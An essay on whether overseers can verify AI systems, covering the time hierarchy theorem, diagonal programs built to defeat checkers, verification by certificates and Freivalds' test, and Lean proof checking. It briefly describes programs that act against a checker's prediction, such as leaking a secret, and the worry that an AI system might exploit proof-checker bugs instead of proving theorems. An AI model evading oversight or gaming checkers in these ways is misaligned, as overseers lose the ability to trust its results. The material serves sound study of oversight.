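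Errors in the other direction, where the test passes a bad program, were rare among programs that nobody had designed to cause them. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% eventually performed the forbidden operation. An eight-step test missed none of the bad programs with 4 instructions, but it missed 30.2% of those with 24. Tests of 128 steps or more missed none. These results offer some reassurance about accidents, but they are much weaker evidence about a system whose makers had some reason to get it past the test, or whose training favored passing it.

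### The same question without a time limit

Without the time limit T, the overseer must determine whether M will ever produce the forbidden output on x. This is a form of the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case, however long it runs. An overseer watching the system can confirm misbehavior when it happens, but a system that has been harmless for a year may still misbehave at the next step. With a time limit, the overseer can always get the correct answer by running the system until the limit, but the hierarchy theorem rules out a checker that is correct in every case and takes much less time.

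Much of the writing on whether anyone can verify AI starts from the halting problem, and several papers then add a limit to escape it:

- Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, describe an AI model that runs its verifier on itself and then does the opposite. They propose that designers force every system to halt after a fixed number of steps. Whether it is aligned then becomes decidable, "although not necessarily tractable".
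- *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no program can decide in general whether an agent will ever violate corrigibility, which roughly means accepting correction and shutdown. Over a finite horizon, a verifier that uses random choices can check safety in polynomial time. This doesn't conflict with the limit above, since a check can take polynomial time and still take as long as the system did.
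- Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, study agents that write programs and run them as tools. With no limits, safety is undecidable. With limits on the agent's context, the size of the values it handles and its running time, safety is decidable but PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

Franco and Gershenson call the bounded problem intractable, but that depends on PSPACE being larger than P, which nobody has proved. The lower bound in Pérez-Acle's paper doesn't depend on this, because the time limit there can be exponentially larger than the length of the text that specifies it, so the diagonal argument applies directly.

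Real computers are finite, so the halting problem does not arise for them, but checking their programs can still take too long. A program that uses m bits of memory and receives no new input can be in at most 2^m different configurations. If it has been harmless for 2^m steps, it has repeated a configuration and will be harmless forever. Asking whether it ever does harm is therefore the same as asking whether it does harm within T = 2^m steps, and the hierarchy theorem applies to that question. Even for 100 bits, that is far too many steps to run, and Pérez-Acle shows that a checker that is always right needs on the order of 2^m steps for some programs. Such a checker also needs about as much memory as the programs it checks, or more.

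### When the checker is allowed to say "don't know"

An overseer who admits ignorance makes no false claims, and one might hope that this removes the problem. Panigrahy, a researcher at Google, and Sharan, at the University of Southern California, worked out what happens to such a checker. In Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, the checker is itself an AI system, which receives a problem and either answers or abstains. They define three properties:

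- The system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct. It may abstain as often as it likes.
- A group of people trust the system if they assume that it is accurate. They may have a proof, a long track record or no good reason at all.
- The system has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Their main theorem is that no system has all three. One of the tasks they use is time-bounded halting, which is to decide whether a given program halts on a given input within T steps. Let A be a deterministic AI system that answers "halts", "does not halt" or "don't know". They construct a program that takes a program P as input and runs A on the question of whether P halts on its own text within T steps. If A answers "does not halt", the constructed program halts at once. Otherwise it loops forever.

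When the constructed program runs on its own text, it can halt only after A answers that it does not halt within T steps. If A is accurate, that answer is true, so the program does not halt within T steps. But A cannot give this answer in fewer than T − c steps, where c is a small constant for the extra instructions, because the program would then halt within the limit and A would be wrong. A would also be wrong to answer "halts", because the program would then loop forever. An accurate A that stops in fewer than T − c steps must therefore answer "don't know", even though anyone who trusts A can follow this argument and conclude that the program does not halt within T steps.

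The length of that proof does not grow with T, but A's running time must. Panigrahy and Sharan restate the result for a graph with T points, in which each point is a configuration of the program and each link is one step. The system needs almost T steps to establish that no path leads to a certain point, although this fact has a proof of constant length. Their appendix gives the opposite case, in which a program halts within T + c steps but an accurate system that always finishes within T steps never confirms this. Another version replaces halting with harmful behaviour. If A always finishes and does not itself behave harmfully, it must withhold approval from a program that is harmless.

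Weakening the accuracy requirement does not help much. Suppose A can randomize its answers and only has to be calibrated, meaning that its probability of answering "halts" is within 0.25 of the true probability that the program halts. If A always finishes, it still always abstains on some program that halts with probability at least 0.99.

The theorem is useful for oversight because it shows that the harmless programs a sound checker cannot clear in time include some whose harmlessness can be proved in a paragraph.

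The comparison with humans deserves more caution because the person's proof assumes that A is accurate. If it isn't, she has proved nothing. She also has an advantage over A that has little to do with intelligence, because the program doesn't run *her*. If A reached the same conclusion by the same reasoning and announced it in time, the announcement would make it false. A program that could run a copy of the person would put her in the same position. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that human reasoning is superior, and they distinguish their result from John Lucas and Roger Penrose's disputed argument that Gödel's theorem puts human minds beyond any machine.

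Their standard for human-level reasoning is also strict, since a system fails it by getting a single contrived case wrong. They accept that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Its designers could even teach it the answer for the program it failed on, but that would produce a new system, A′, and the same construction yields a program that A′ fails on.

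## What the theorem does not show about a particular AI system

The time hierarchy theorem does not settle whether the dispatcher can check her route planner. Nobody designed the planner to contradict her, whereas the systems in the last section defeated an overseer because they were designed to.

### From some system to this one

The theorem shows that there is a problem no fast machine solves. To apply it to the planner, one would have to show that predicting the planner's behaviour is such a problem, and a long running time doesn't show that. Suppose the planner searches for six hours, and the last few lines of its code then discard any route that crosses the weak bridge. The dispatcher can't predict tonight's route in ten minutes, but she can read those lines and know that no van will cross the bridge, whatever the orders are and whatever the search finds.

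The behavior of the systems in the proofs does depend on the whole computation, because each system first computes the overseer's verdict and then acts in a way that makes it wrong. Pérez-Acle extends this method to other properties. One program publishes a secret if the checker predicts that it won't, and otherwise publishes nothing. Another never responds if the checker predicts that it will. The method therefore applies to properties that people care about, such as confidentiality, but each of these programs still contains a copy of the checker it defeats.

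*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) similarly proves that no fixed formal verifier can certify every system behaviour that complies with a policy, once the behaviours are complex enough. (The complexity of a string is roughly the length of the shortest program that prints it.) The paper states that this limit applies to universal verification, not to certifying a single case, and it recommends that each system come with its own certificate.

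For one system and one precisely stated property, either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is correct, but the overseer has to know which to trust. The theorem limits how fast a correct program can run but doesn't measure how hard it is to find one.

### Rare failures and common ones

The theorem rules out fast programs that are right on every input. An overseer can make some errors and still be right about nearly everything she checks. *Time Hierarchies* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2007) points out that the theorem guarantees infinitely many errors, since a programmer could fix finitely many with a table of correct answers. These errors can still be very rare among all inputs.

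Goldmann, Grape and Hastad (1997), in *On Average Time Hierarchies*, calculate what share of inputs must be hard for a given machine. In their version of the standard construction, a machine must be slow or wrong on long inputs that begin with its own description. If the description takes c bits, including an end marker, these make up a share 2^−c of all long inputs. For a checker with 1,000 bits of code, about as much as 125 characters of text, the guaranteed share is about one input in 10^301, and it is even smaller for longer checkers. The true share may be much larger, but the proof doesn't show that it is.

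The same doubt applies to better-known questions, such as whether P equals NP. Fortnow and Santhanam note in *Robust Simulations and Significant Separations* that even if P and NP were proved different, NP's hardest problems could still be efficiently solvable on all inputs that anyone encounters in practice.

Stronger versions of the hierarchy theorem close part of this gap:

- If t(n)·log t(n) = o(T(n)), some problem solvable in O(T(n)) steps defeats every t(n)-step machine at every large enough input length. This holds even if the machine gets n − log n bits of advice for each length.
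- With the same gap between t and T, Geske, Huynh and Seiferas proved in 1991 that some problem takes more than t(n) steps on all but finitely many inputs. Their result covers only machines that are always right, so it leaves room for a fast machine that is usually right.
- Wilber removed that room in 1983, although with a wider gap. Take any exponents c < d, with c at least 1. As Pervyshev, in *On Heuristic Time Hierarchies*, states the result, some problem solvable in n^d steps leaves every n^c-step machine right on about half the inputs of each length. The deviation from half is at most 1/n^a, for any a fixed in advance.

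On one of Wilber's problems, an overseer with n^2 steps would do about as well as random guessing, while a system with n^3 steps could get every answer right.

Wilber's problems come from an elaborate diagonalisation. Goldmann and colleagues give a more explicit example. The input is a long string y and a much shorter string x, and the problem is to decide whether every very short program needs more than T steps to print x when given y. Suppose a fast machine could decide this for more than a tiny share of the possible x's. Then a very short program could run that machine on every x and print the first one it identifies as needing more than T steps. But this program would itself print that x within T steps, a contradiction.

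A correct machine must therefore be slow on almost every input. In one version, the formula for the share of possible exceptions gives about 0.004% at input length n = 1,000. But the bound is looser, because "slow" here means slower than a limit more than n^2 times smaller than T.

All these shares treat every string of a given length as equally likely. The dispatcher's inputs are lists of addresses in one city, and a check that fails on half of all strings might never fail on those. It might also be reliable on ordinary orders but useless on orders an attacker picks. Leonid Levin's 1986 theory of average-case complexity therefore treats the probability distribution as part of the problem. The stronger theorems show that a problem can be hard on nearly all inputs, but they don't show that a trained model's everyday inputs are hard.

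### One finite network

The time hierarchy theorem compares how fast time bounds grow as inputs get longer without limit. But a trained network has, in practice, a maximum input length, so it has only finitely many possible inputs. A Turing machine can store the answers for all of them in its states and give the right one as soon as it has read the input. The theorem can't exclude this machine, because it restricts the number of steps a machine takes and not the machine's size. But for 300-bit inputs, the table of answers would have about 2 × 10^90 entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

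Theorists measure the difficulty of a finite problem by the size of the smallest circuit that solves it. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes two bits and outputs one, and its size is the number of gates. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Each circuit handles inputs of one length. Circuit size doesn't include the time spent on design, so a lower bound on size applies even to an overseer who spent years building a checker for that one problem.

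Such a bound also limits programs. *Circuit Size versus Uniform Complexity* (Beame, 2008) explains how to turn a program that takes T steps into a circuit with about T·log T gates, times a constant that depends on the program. The logarithm comes from the 1966 simulation by Hennie and Stearns, which can be arranged so that the tape heads move the same way on every input.

Circuits also have a size hierarchy. *Code as data, data as code* (2019), a textbook chapter, proves that for any size s from 10n up to about 0.1 × 2^n/n, circuits with s + 10n gates can compute some function of n bits that circuits with s gates cannot. There are far more functions of n bits than there are small circuits, so some function f needs more gates than the top of that range. The proof starts with the function that always outputs 0 and changes its outputs to match f, one input at a time. Each change adds at most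 10n gates to the number needed. The first function needs fewer than s gates and f needs more, so some change along the way produces a function that needs more than s gates but at most s + 10n.

This is another existence proof. In 2019 the chapter could not give an explicit function that can be computed with n^2 gates but not with 100n gates, although it suggested integer multiplication as a likely example.

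Counting arguments also show that most functions of n bits need close to 2^n/n gates. For 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, that is around 10^28 gates. No model does nearly that much computation on a prompt, so the functions that real networks compute all need far fewer gates than most functions do. A circuit that predicts a network's output needn't be larger than the network itself. Counting arguments don't show whether a much smaller circuit could predict that output, or answer the one question an overseer has about it.

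A numerical lower bound is known for one concrete problem, deciding whether sentences in a logic called WS1S are true. These sentences are about whole numbers and finite sets of them. For example, one true sentence states that for every finite set of numbers, some number is larger than all its members. Given enough time, an algorithm can decide whether any sentence in this logic is true. But *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem*, by Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer, proves that a circuit that correctly judges every sentence of up to 610 characters needs more than 10^125 gates. Stockmeyer and Meyer chose that figure because a universe with a radius of 20 billion light years has room for at most 10^125 protons.

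The result first appeared in Stockmeyer's 1974 thesis, which used sentences of 616 characters, a bound of 10^123 gates and a smaller universe. Fortnow (2005) redid the calculation in *Beyond NP* for a universe about seven times as wide and needed only three more characters. Random choices don't help much, because a circuit that uses them and judges each sentence correctly with probability at least 2/3 still needs more than 10^125 gates for sentences of up to 614 characters.

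The proof, for ordinary circuits and 614 characters, goes as follows:

1. Counting shows that some function of 445 bits needs more than 2^435/5 gates.
2. A short formula can pick out one such function. The logician Andrzej Ehrenfeucht had used this idea in 1967, describing a hard function as the first in alphabetical order that needs the largest possible circuit.
3. For each input to the function, a sentence of at most 614 characters states that the function's value there is 1.
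4. A circuit that judged these sentences could compute the function, with about 2 × 10^11 extra gates to translate inputs into sentences. It must therefore have more than 2^432 gates, or about 10^130.

This shows that hardness can begin at realistic input lengths, but it doesn't rule out that failures are rare. The theorem guarantees only that each circuit of 10^125 gates gives at least one wrong answer. Stockmeyer and Meyer could improve on this only by the patching argument. A circuit that is wrong about at most 10^121 sentences of 610 characters still needs at least 10^124 gates, since otherwise adding a table of corrections would produce a correct circuit smaller than the theorem allows. But 10^121 is a negligible share of all the sentences of that length. When they published the proof in a journal in 2002, they called the question of how many sentences must be hard "interesting, important,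 and wide open".

Engineers routinely decide sentences of this logic, WS1S, even though the worst-case time grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height, such as 2^n or 2^(2^n). *MONA Implementation Secrets*, by Klarlund, Møller and Schwartzbach, describes a tool that has been used in numerous applications and is "remarkably efficient in practice". Six years of work made it several orders of magnitude faster than its first version. The formulas that people write to check hardware and programs are evidently much easier to decide than the ones in the proof.

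### Estimates instead of verdicts

An overseer may not need a definite answer for each input. The dispatcher might accept a rough probability that tonight's van will be late, as long as her estimates are good on average. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked in *Time hierarchy theorems for distributional estimation problems* whether extra time always allows better estimates of this kind.

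In Christiano's setup, which he credits to Kosoy, another alignment researcher, each n has a probability distribution over pairs (x, y). The estimator sees x, guesses the number y, and is judged by its average squared error. For example, x could be tonight's orders, and y could be 1 if the van is late and 0 if it isn't. Christiano asked whether there is a problem on which some slower estimator beats every faster one by a fixed margin, for all large enough n. He thought the answer was "almost certainly" yes and suggested a natural candidate: pick a random program with the longer running time and estimate its average output.

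The hierarchy of estimates is harder to prove than the time hierarchy theorem. The usual proof of the theorem works whatever oracle the machines share, but Christiano pointed out that a reflective oracle makes the hierarchy of estimates collapse. Such an oracle answers questions such as "is this program's average output above 1/2?", even about programs that use the oracle. A fast estimator can match any slow one by asking whether the slow one's average output is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten questions are enough to find an average between 0 and 1 to within a thousandth, however long the slow estimator would have taken. Extra time then gives no advantage, so no proof that works with every reflective oracle can establish the hierarchy.

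A program that queries the oracle about itself and does the opposite does not produce the usual contradiction, because the oracle may answer at random in this borderline case. The program can then give each answer half the time, which makes "one half" a correct estimate.

Christiano acknowledged that the argument would be more convincing with an oracle that doesn't toss coins. He guessed that a suitable one exists but wasn't certain.

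A reply in the discussion of the post gives a way to prove at least part of the hierarchy, using the theorem for coin-tossing machines with one bit of advice. By that theorem, there is a problem that a slower machine can solve with one bit of advice and no faster machine can solve with one bit. Fixing the slower machine's bit at 0 gives an ordinary program, and fixing it at 1 gives another. On every input, each program outputs "yes" with some probability, which an estimator can try to approximate. If both programs had fast estimators, a fast machine could use its one bit of advice to choose the right estimator at each input length and solve the hard problem. The theorem rules this out, so at least one of the two programs has no fast estimator.

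Estimation doesn't need the advice because it has no 2/3 rule for a program to break. We can estimate the probability that a program outputs "yes" even if it does so half the time. The one-bit theorem holds even though it would fail if every machine had a reflective oracle, so Christiano's argument rules out the simplest proof but not all the known ones.

A later theorem by He on promise problems leads to the same conclusion without advice. The slower machine in that theorem answers "yes" with some probability on each input, and a fast program that estimated those probabilities closely enough would also solve the promise problem.

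Both arguments require estimators to be close on every input, but Christiano asked about averages. Pervyshev's results on coin-tossing machines are closer to his question. For any fixed bound n^c, there is a problem that some slower polynomial-time machine solves on all but a small and shrinking share of inputs, while no machine limited to n^c steps stays noticeably above 50% accuracy at every input length. If the inputs are uniformly random, the slower machine's squared error shrinks towards zero, while every faster estimator's error is above a fixed level at infinitely many lengths. Christiano wanted a gap at every large length, which these results don't provide.

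### Whether the hard cases are too artificial to matter

Fortnow describes the first problems from the hierarchy theorem as "quite artificial", but more natural examples soon followed. In 1972 Meyer and Stockmeyer studied regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings, such as all strings with two 0s in a row. They added a squaring symbol, which stands for writing a pattern twice in a row, so seven squarings turn a single 0 into a run of 128. They proved that deciding whether such a pattern matches every possible string takes exponential memory, and therefore exponential time. This problem might well come up in practice, for example when someone writes a filter as a set of patterns and wants to know whether it catches everything.

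Like the proof for n-by-n chess, this proof uses a translation. It turns any computation that uses exponential memory into a question about a pattern. Such results concern the worst cases of whole problems, so a particular pattern or chess position may still be easy.

The strongest evidence that the hard cases aren't confined to puzzles about logic or board games comes from work on AI models. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no external filter much faster than the model can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. People want overseers to do this kind of filtering. However, the result doesn't show that this limit applies to any model now in use.

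## Answers that cost less to check than to find

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) applies the time hierarchy theorem to language models now in use. Sikka and Sikka argue that beyond a certain complexity, a model can neither carry out a task nor verify that someone else has carried it out correctly. If that were right, it would be pointless to have one AI agent check another's hardest work.

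### The case against AI checkers

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a list of d numbers. To choose the next token, it compares the tokens with one another, which takes about N²·d operations for an input of N tokens. The number of operations depends on the length of the input but not on how hard the question is. Sikka and Sikka measured this on a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which performed exactly 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token input, whether it was a question about renewable energy or an algebra puzzle.

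Their theorem is that if a prompt of N tokens contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, where n < N, a language model or an agent built on one "will unavoidably hallucinate" in its response. They count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model carried out the task incorrectly and was right by accident. In the proof, they cite the time hierarchy theorem and conclude that infinitely many tasks take more than N²·d time.

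Sikka and Sikka give three main examples:

- Listing every string of k tokens from a set of n tokens takes about n^k steps, because there are n^k strings.
- Multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which are square tables of numbers, takes about n^3 steps by the method taught in school.
- Verifying that a route through n cities is the shortest means comparing it with all (n − 1)!/2 possible routes, or about 6 × 10^16 for twenty cities.

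They then suppose that one agent solves a problem of complexity n^3 and a second agent, also limited to N²·d operations, has to verify the solution. They argue that verification would in general take at least n^3 steps, so the second agent can't do it reliably. They are thinking of agents that make payments, file taxes, run industrial equipment and write software.

A checker with a fixed number of operations can't do a task that needs more, and training won't change that. But N²·d is a poor estimate of how much computation a language model can use to produce an answer.

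### One pass and many passes

N²·d estimates the number of operations in one pass through the network, which produces one token. It isn't a very good estimate when the prompt is short. For 17 tokens, the model performs 109 billion operations, or about two per token for each of its 3.2 billion parameters, while N²·d is less than a million in each layer.

Most modern models write intermediate text, called chain-of-thought, before they answer. They make a new pass for every token they write, and each pass takes in all the text so far. The number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the total length, so a model that reads a 1,000-token prompt and writes 99,000 more tokens before it answers makes about 10,000 times as many comparisons as it would for the prompt alone.

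*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what theorists have proved about how much it helps. A transformer is the type of network behind essentially all large language models. The results below are for idealised transformers that have a fixed number of layers and accept inputs of any length n. These transformers store numbers to about log n bits of precision, except in some of the results in the last row.

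| Tokens written before the answer | Problems the transformer can decide |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Only problems solvable in about n^2 steps |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Any problem a Turing machine can decide |

TC0 contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve in a fixed number of consecutive stages, however long the input is. Each gate can have any number of inputs, and some gates output whichever value most of their inputs have. Theorists believe that TC0 is much smaller than P but haven't proved it. If they are right, a single pass is even more limited than Sikka and Sikka suppose, because it does nearly all its operations in parallel and can't do a long calculation in which each step depends on the last.

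The model can get around this by writing, because it can use its own text as the tape of a Turing machine. To simulate one step, it has to find the symbol under the machine's head. It adds up all the head's movements so far to get the current position, then looks up what the machine wrote the last time the head was there. The model can do this in one pass, so simulating T steps takes on the order of T tokens.

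The table also gives a correct version of Sikka and Sikka's theorem. A transformer that writes only about n tokens can't solve anything that takes much more than n^2 steps, so by the time hierarchy theorem there is a problem solvable in n^3 steps that it gets wrong on some input. A transformer that can write on the order of n^3 tokens can solve that problem.

Sikka and Sikka anticipated this reply. They doubt that reasoning models, which write a long chain-of-thought before they answer, escape the limit, because each token still comes from the same basic operation and the task may be too complex for that operation. But the simulation only needs each pass to do one small step. They also argue that models get far too few tokens for many complex tasks. This objection is better, since n^3 tokens is a billion when n is only 1,000. However, the token limit is a matter of cost, and a customer who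 needs a more thorough check can pay for more tokens.

They also cite experiments by Apple researchers in which reasoning models failed on harder versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. A stack of n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is more than a million for twenty discs. Any machine that has to list the moves needs at least that many steps, so the example is weak evidence about language models in particular.

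The results in the table show what a transformer could do if training found the right weights, which it may not. Even then, a real model might make a mistake somewhere in a million steps. A model can avoid carrying out the steps itself by using tools. For example, it can write a ten-line program that prints the moves for the Towers of Hanoi, which an ordinary computer can run without mistakes. Sikka and Sikka accept that composite systems and groups of models can do more than one model alone. So the t(n) in the theorem should cover all the computation the checker can use, including all its passes and all the programs it runs.

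### Tasks that look harder than they are

Sikka and Sikka's proof has another gap, which remains even with a larger budget. The time hierarchy theorem shows that some problems need nearly n^3 steps, but it doesn't show that matrix multiplication, or any other familiar task, is one of them. The usual method for a task shows only how many steps are enough.

As examples, the paper says that a model limited to N²·d operations can't list all the strings of k tokens from a set of n, or work out how many there are. Writing the list does take n^k steps, but the number of strings is just n^k. For strings of 100 tokens from a set of two, that is 2^100, which takes eight multiplications to compute.

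The matrix example is wrong because the prompt has to contain both matrices, which have 2n^2 entries between them. If each entry takes at least one token, N is at least 2n^2, and the theorem's budget of N²·d is at least 4n^4·d. This is more than n^3, so the budget is large enough for the task that the theorem supposedly rules out. The same error affects another of the paper's examples, the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which takes a table of n^2 distances and finds the shortest path between every pair of n points in about n^3 steps.

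None of this shows that a language model would multiply two large matrices correctly, but an overseer can check the product without multiplying the matrices.

### Freivalds' test

In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, found a fast way to check a matrix product. Suppose a system receives the matrices A and B and reports that their product is C. The overseer does the following:

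1. Toss a coin n times to get a column r of n numbers, each 0 or 1.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r, and reject C if this differs from the result of step 2.

Multiplying a matrix by a column takes n^2 multiplications, so one round takes 3n^2. The test never rejects a correct C, because the two results are then equal for every outcome of the coin flips. If C is wrong, it passes a round with probability at most 1/2.

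For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the system reports 51 instead of 50. The coins can land in four equally likely ways, and two of them expose the error.

| r | A·(B·r) | C·r | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | reject |
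| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | reject |

The test misses a wrong C with probability at most 1/2. If C is wrong, the error matrix E = AB − C has a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. The test misses the errors only if E·r is zero in every row. Row i of E·r is that nonzero entry times the j-th coin, plus a contribution from the other coins. Whatever the other coins contribute, changing the j-th coin from 0 to 1 changes the sum, so at most one of the two values makes it zero.

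If the overseer draws new random bits for each round, a wrong product passes all twenty rounds with probability at most 1/2^20, less than one in a million. For n = 10,000, twenty rounds take about 6 × 10^9 multiplications, while computing the product by the schoolbook method takes 10^12. At a billion multiplications a second, the overseer needs six seconds to check a product that takes the system about 17 minutes to compute.

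The guarantee covers every A, B and C. A system can't get around it by making its errors in unusual places, because the only randomness is in the overseer's coin tosses. But she must toss the coins after the system has reported C. If the system had access to r beforehand and r was (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column of C and the check would not detect it.

Freivalds' test is consistent with the limit on an overseer working alone. That limit applies to checking what an arbitrary program does, when the output may be a single "yes" or "no" with no structure she can use to check it. Here the output has n^2 entries, all related algebraically to A and B. She is also doing an answer check, not a run check, so a correct product passes even if the system copied it.

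### The least a product can cost

The figure of 10^12 multiplications is for the school method, and faster methods exist. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two n × n matrices in about n^2.81 operations, and by 2024 the exponent was down to about 2.371. Many researchers expected it to reach 2 eventually, in which case computing a product would take hardly any longer than checking it.

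On 2 October 2026, OpenAI released a method that multiplies two n × n matrices in about n^2.25 operations, as Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Later that month, the theorist Amir Shpilka published an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4* (2026). On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that no method has a smaller exponent, along with a version written for a computer to check. Computing a product therefore takes longer than checking it by a factor that grows like n^0.25. Ignoring constant factors, this is tenfold for n = 10,000.

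The lower bound applies to arithmetic circuits, in which each gate adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two whole numbers or fractions in one operation, however many digits the numbers have. Such a circuit needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions to multiply two n-by-n matrices, even if additions are not counted. The bound does not cover programs that work on the individual digits of the entries.

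For n = 10,000, the bound is 5 × 10^8 operations, fewer than the 6 × 10^9 in twenty rounds of Freivalds' test. The bound is larger than twenty rounds only for matrices with more than about 200 million rows. But the overseer can use fewer rounds by choosing each entry of r from a million numbers instead of just 0 and 1. At most one of the million choices can then hide a given error, so one round is enough for an error probability of one in a million. That round takes 3 × 10^8 multiplications, fewer than the operations any arithmetic circuit needs to compute the product. However, the circuit model doesn't count the extra work a real computer does to multiply longer numbers.

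### Is this the shortest route?

Sikka and Sikka's travelling-salesman example raises a harder problem for the overseer, though their figures exaggerate it. They assume that the checker uses no precomputed bounds, heuristics or approximations, and conclude that it has to compare the route with every other route. But a 1962 method that stores and reuses partial routes finds the exact answer without any of these. For twenty cities, it needs about 4 × 10^8 steps, while comparing every route takes 6 × 10^16. At a billion steps a second, the method takes less than half a second instead of almost two years.

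The method works through sets of cities, starting with the smallest. For each city in each set, it stores the length of the shortest path that starts at the depot, visits the whole set and ends at that city. If two paths visit the same cities in a different order and end at the same city, only the shorter one can be part of the best route, so the method discards the longer one and every route that begins with it.

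The number of sets doubles with every extra city, so for the dispatcher's forty stops the method takes about 1.8 × 10^15 steps, or 20 days at the same speed. She has ten minutes, and her printout describes only one route, which is 176 kilometres long.

The planner could also print a number for each stop, called a radius, chosen so that the radii of any two stops add up to no more than the distance between them. Every road on a round trip is then at least as long as the sum of the radii of the two stops it joins. Each stop is on two of these roads, so the whole trip is at least twice as long as the sum of all the radii. If the radii add up to 86 kilometres, no round trip is shorter than 172 kilometres, and the printed route of 176 kilometres is within 4 kilometres of the best.

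The dispatcher's computer can check the 780 pairs of stops in a fraction of a second. The planner may have taken hours to find good radii, but the dispatcher doesn't have to trust it, because bad radii would either fail the check or give a useless bound. The radii are therefore a certificate that the route is nearly the shortest.

The radii often can't prove that a route is the shortest, because on many maps even the best radii give a bound below the true length. The planner can narrow the gap by adding more numbers, such as the width of a "moat" around a group of stops, which every round trip has to cross at least twice. But nobody knows a type of certificate that is short on every map and always closes the gap. If one exists, then every "no" answer to every problem in NP has a short certificate, just as every "yes" answer does. Whether that is true is an open question.

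### Seventeen million lines of proof

Mathematical proofs can take far less work to check than to find, particularly if they are written for a computer. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and basic rules of logic. Software generally does this checking because there are so many steps. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and a Lean checker needs no mathematical insight because it only has to confirm that each step follows the rules.

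The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero, and it bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes as probably more than all the Lean code humans have ever written. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the next day that the proof was correct, though nobody could have read it in that time.

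*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the checker con-leche checked the whole exported proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and that another checker, nanoda, took just under 28 minutes on 80. That is about 3.5 hours and 37 hours of work for a single thread. These times exclude compiling the source code and exporting the proof, but anyone can download the export and start from there.

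On 25 November, Luke Sernau, also of Anthropic, and colleagues used Claude to rewrite the proof in a much shorter form, at about 76,000 lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that six checkers accepted the shorter version in a five-hour run.

A traditional proof is much slower to check. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. They were still working through it when Williams wrote on 24 November.

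Some formal proofs, however, take a lot of compute to check. Another team used Lean to verify the Riemann hypothesis only up to a height of 10^8, which covers roughly the first 250 million zeros. TheHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon, quoted the team's figures of 240 million lines of code and more than 240,000 processor hours on a supercomputer to build it. Alpöge's proof covers all of the infinitely many zeros in a fraction of the length. The compute needed for a check depends on the argument the prover has found. If the prover finds only a brute-force calculation, the checker may need most of the compute that the calculation took.

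The checker also has to be trustworthy. In Lean, a small program called the kernel has to approve every proof. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who created con-leche, describes a spike in the number of bugs people found in the kernel and other checkers during 2026, as AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner has not seen one do this without being asked, but an overseer can't assume that an untrusted system won't.

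The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore used several independent checkers, written in different programming languages. Two, including con-leche, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound. The communities also ran the checks on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the source files could not interfere.

Even these checkers have time bounds. One of them, lean4lean, reached its default step limit on five of the proof's 175,187 modules. It accepted all five once Sutherland raised the limit.

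### What people still have to read

A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes the theorem stated in the code, but a person still has to read that statement and decide whether it is the theorem people care about.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example of how a theorem can be misstated in Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem says that if n is at least 3, no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n. Someone might write this in Lean as a claim about all "natural numbers". But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3, so that claim is false.

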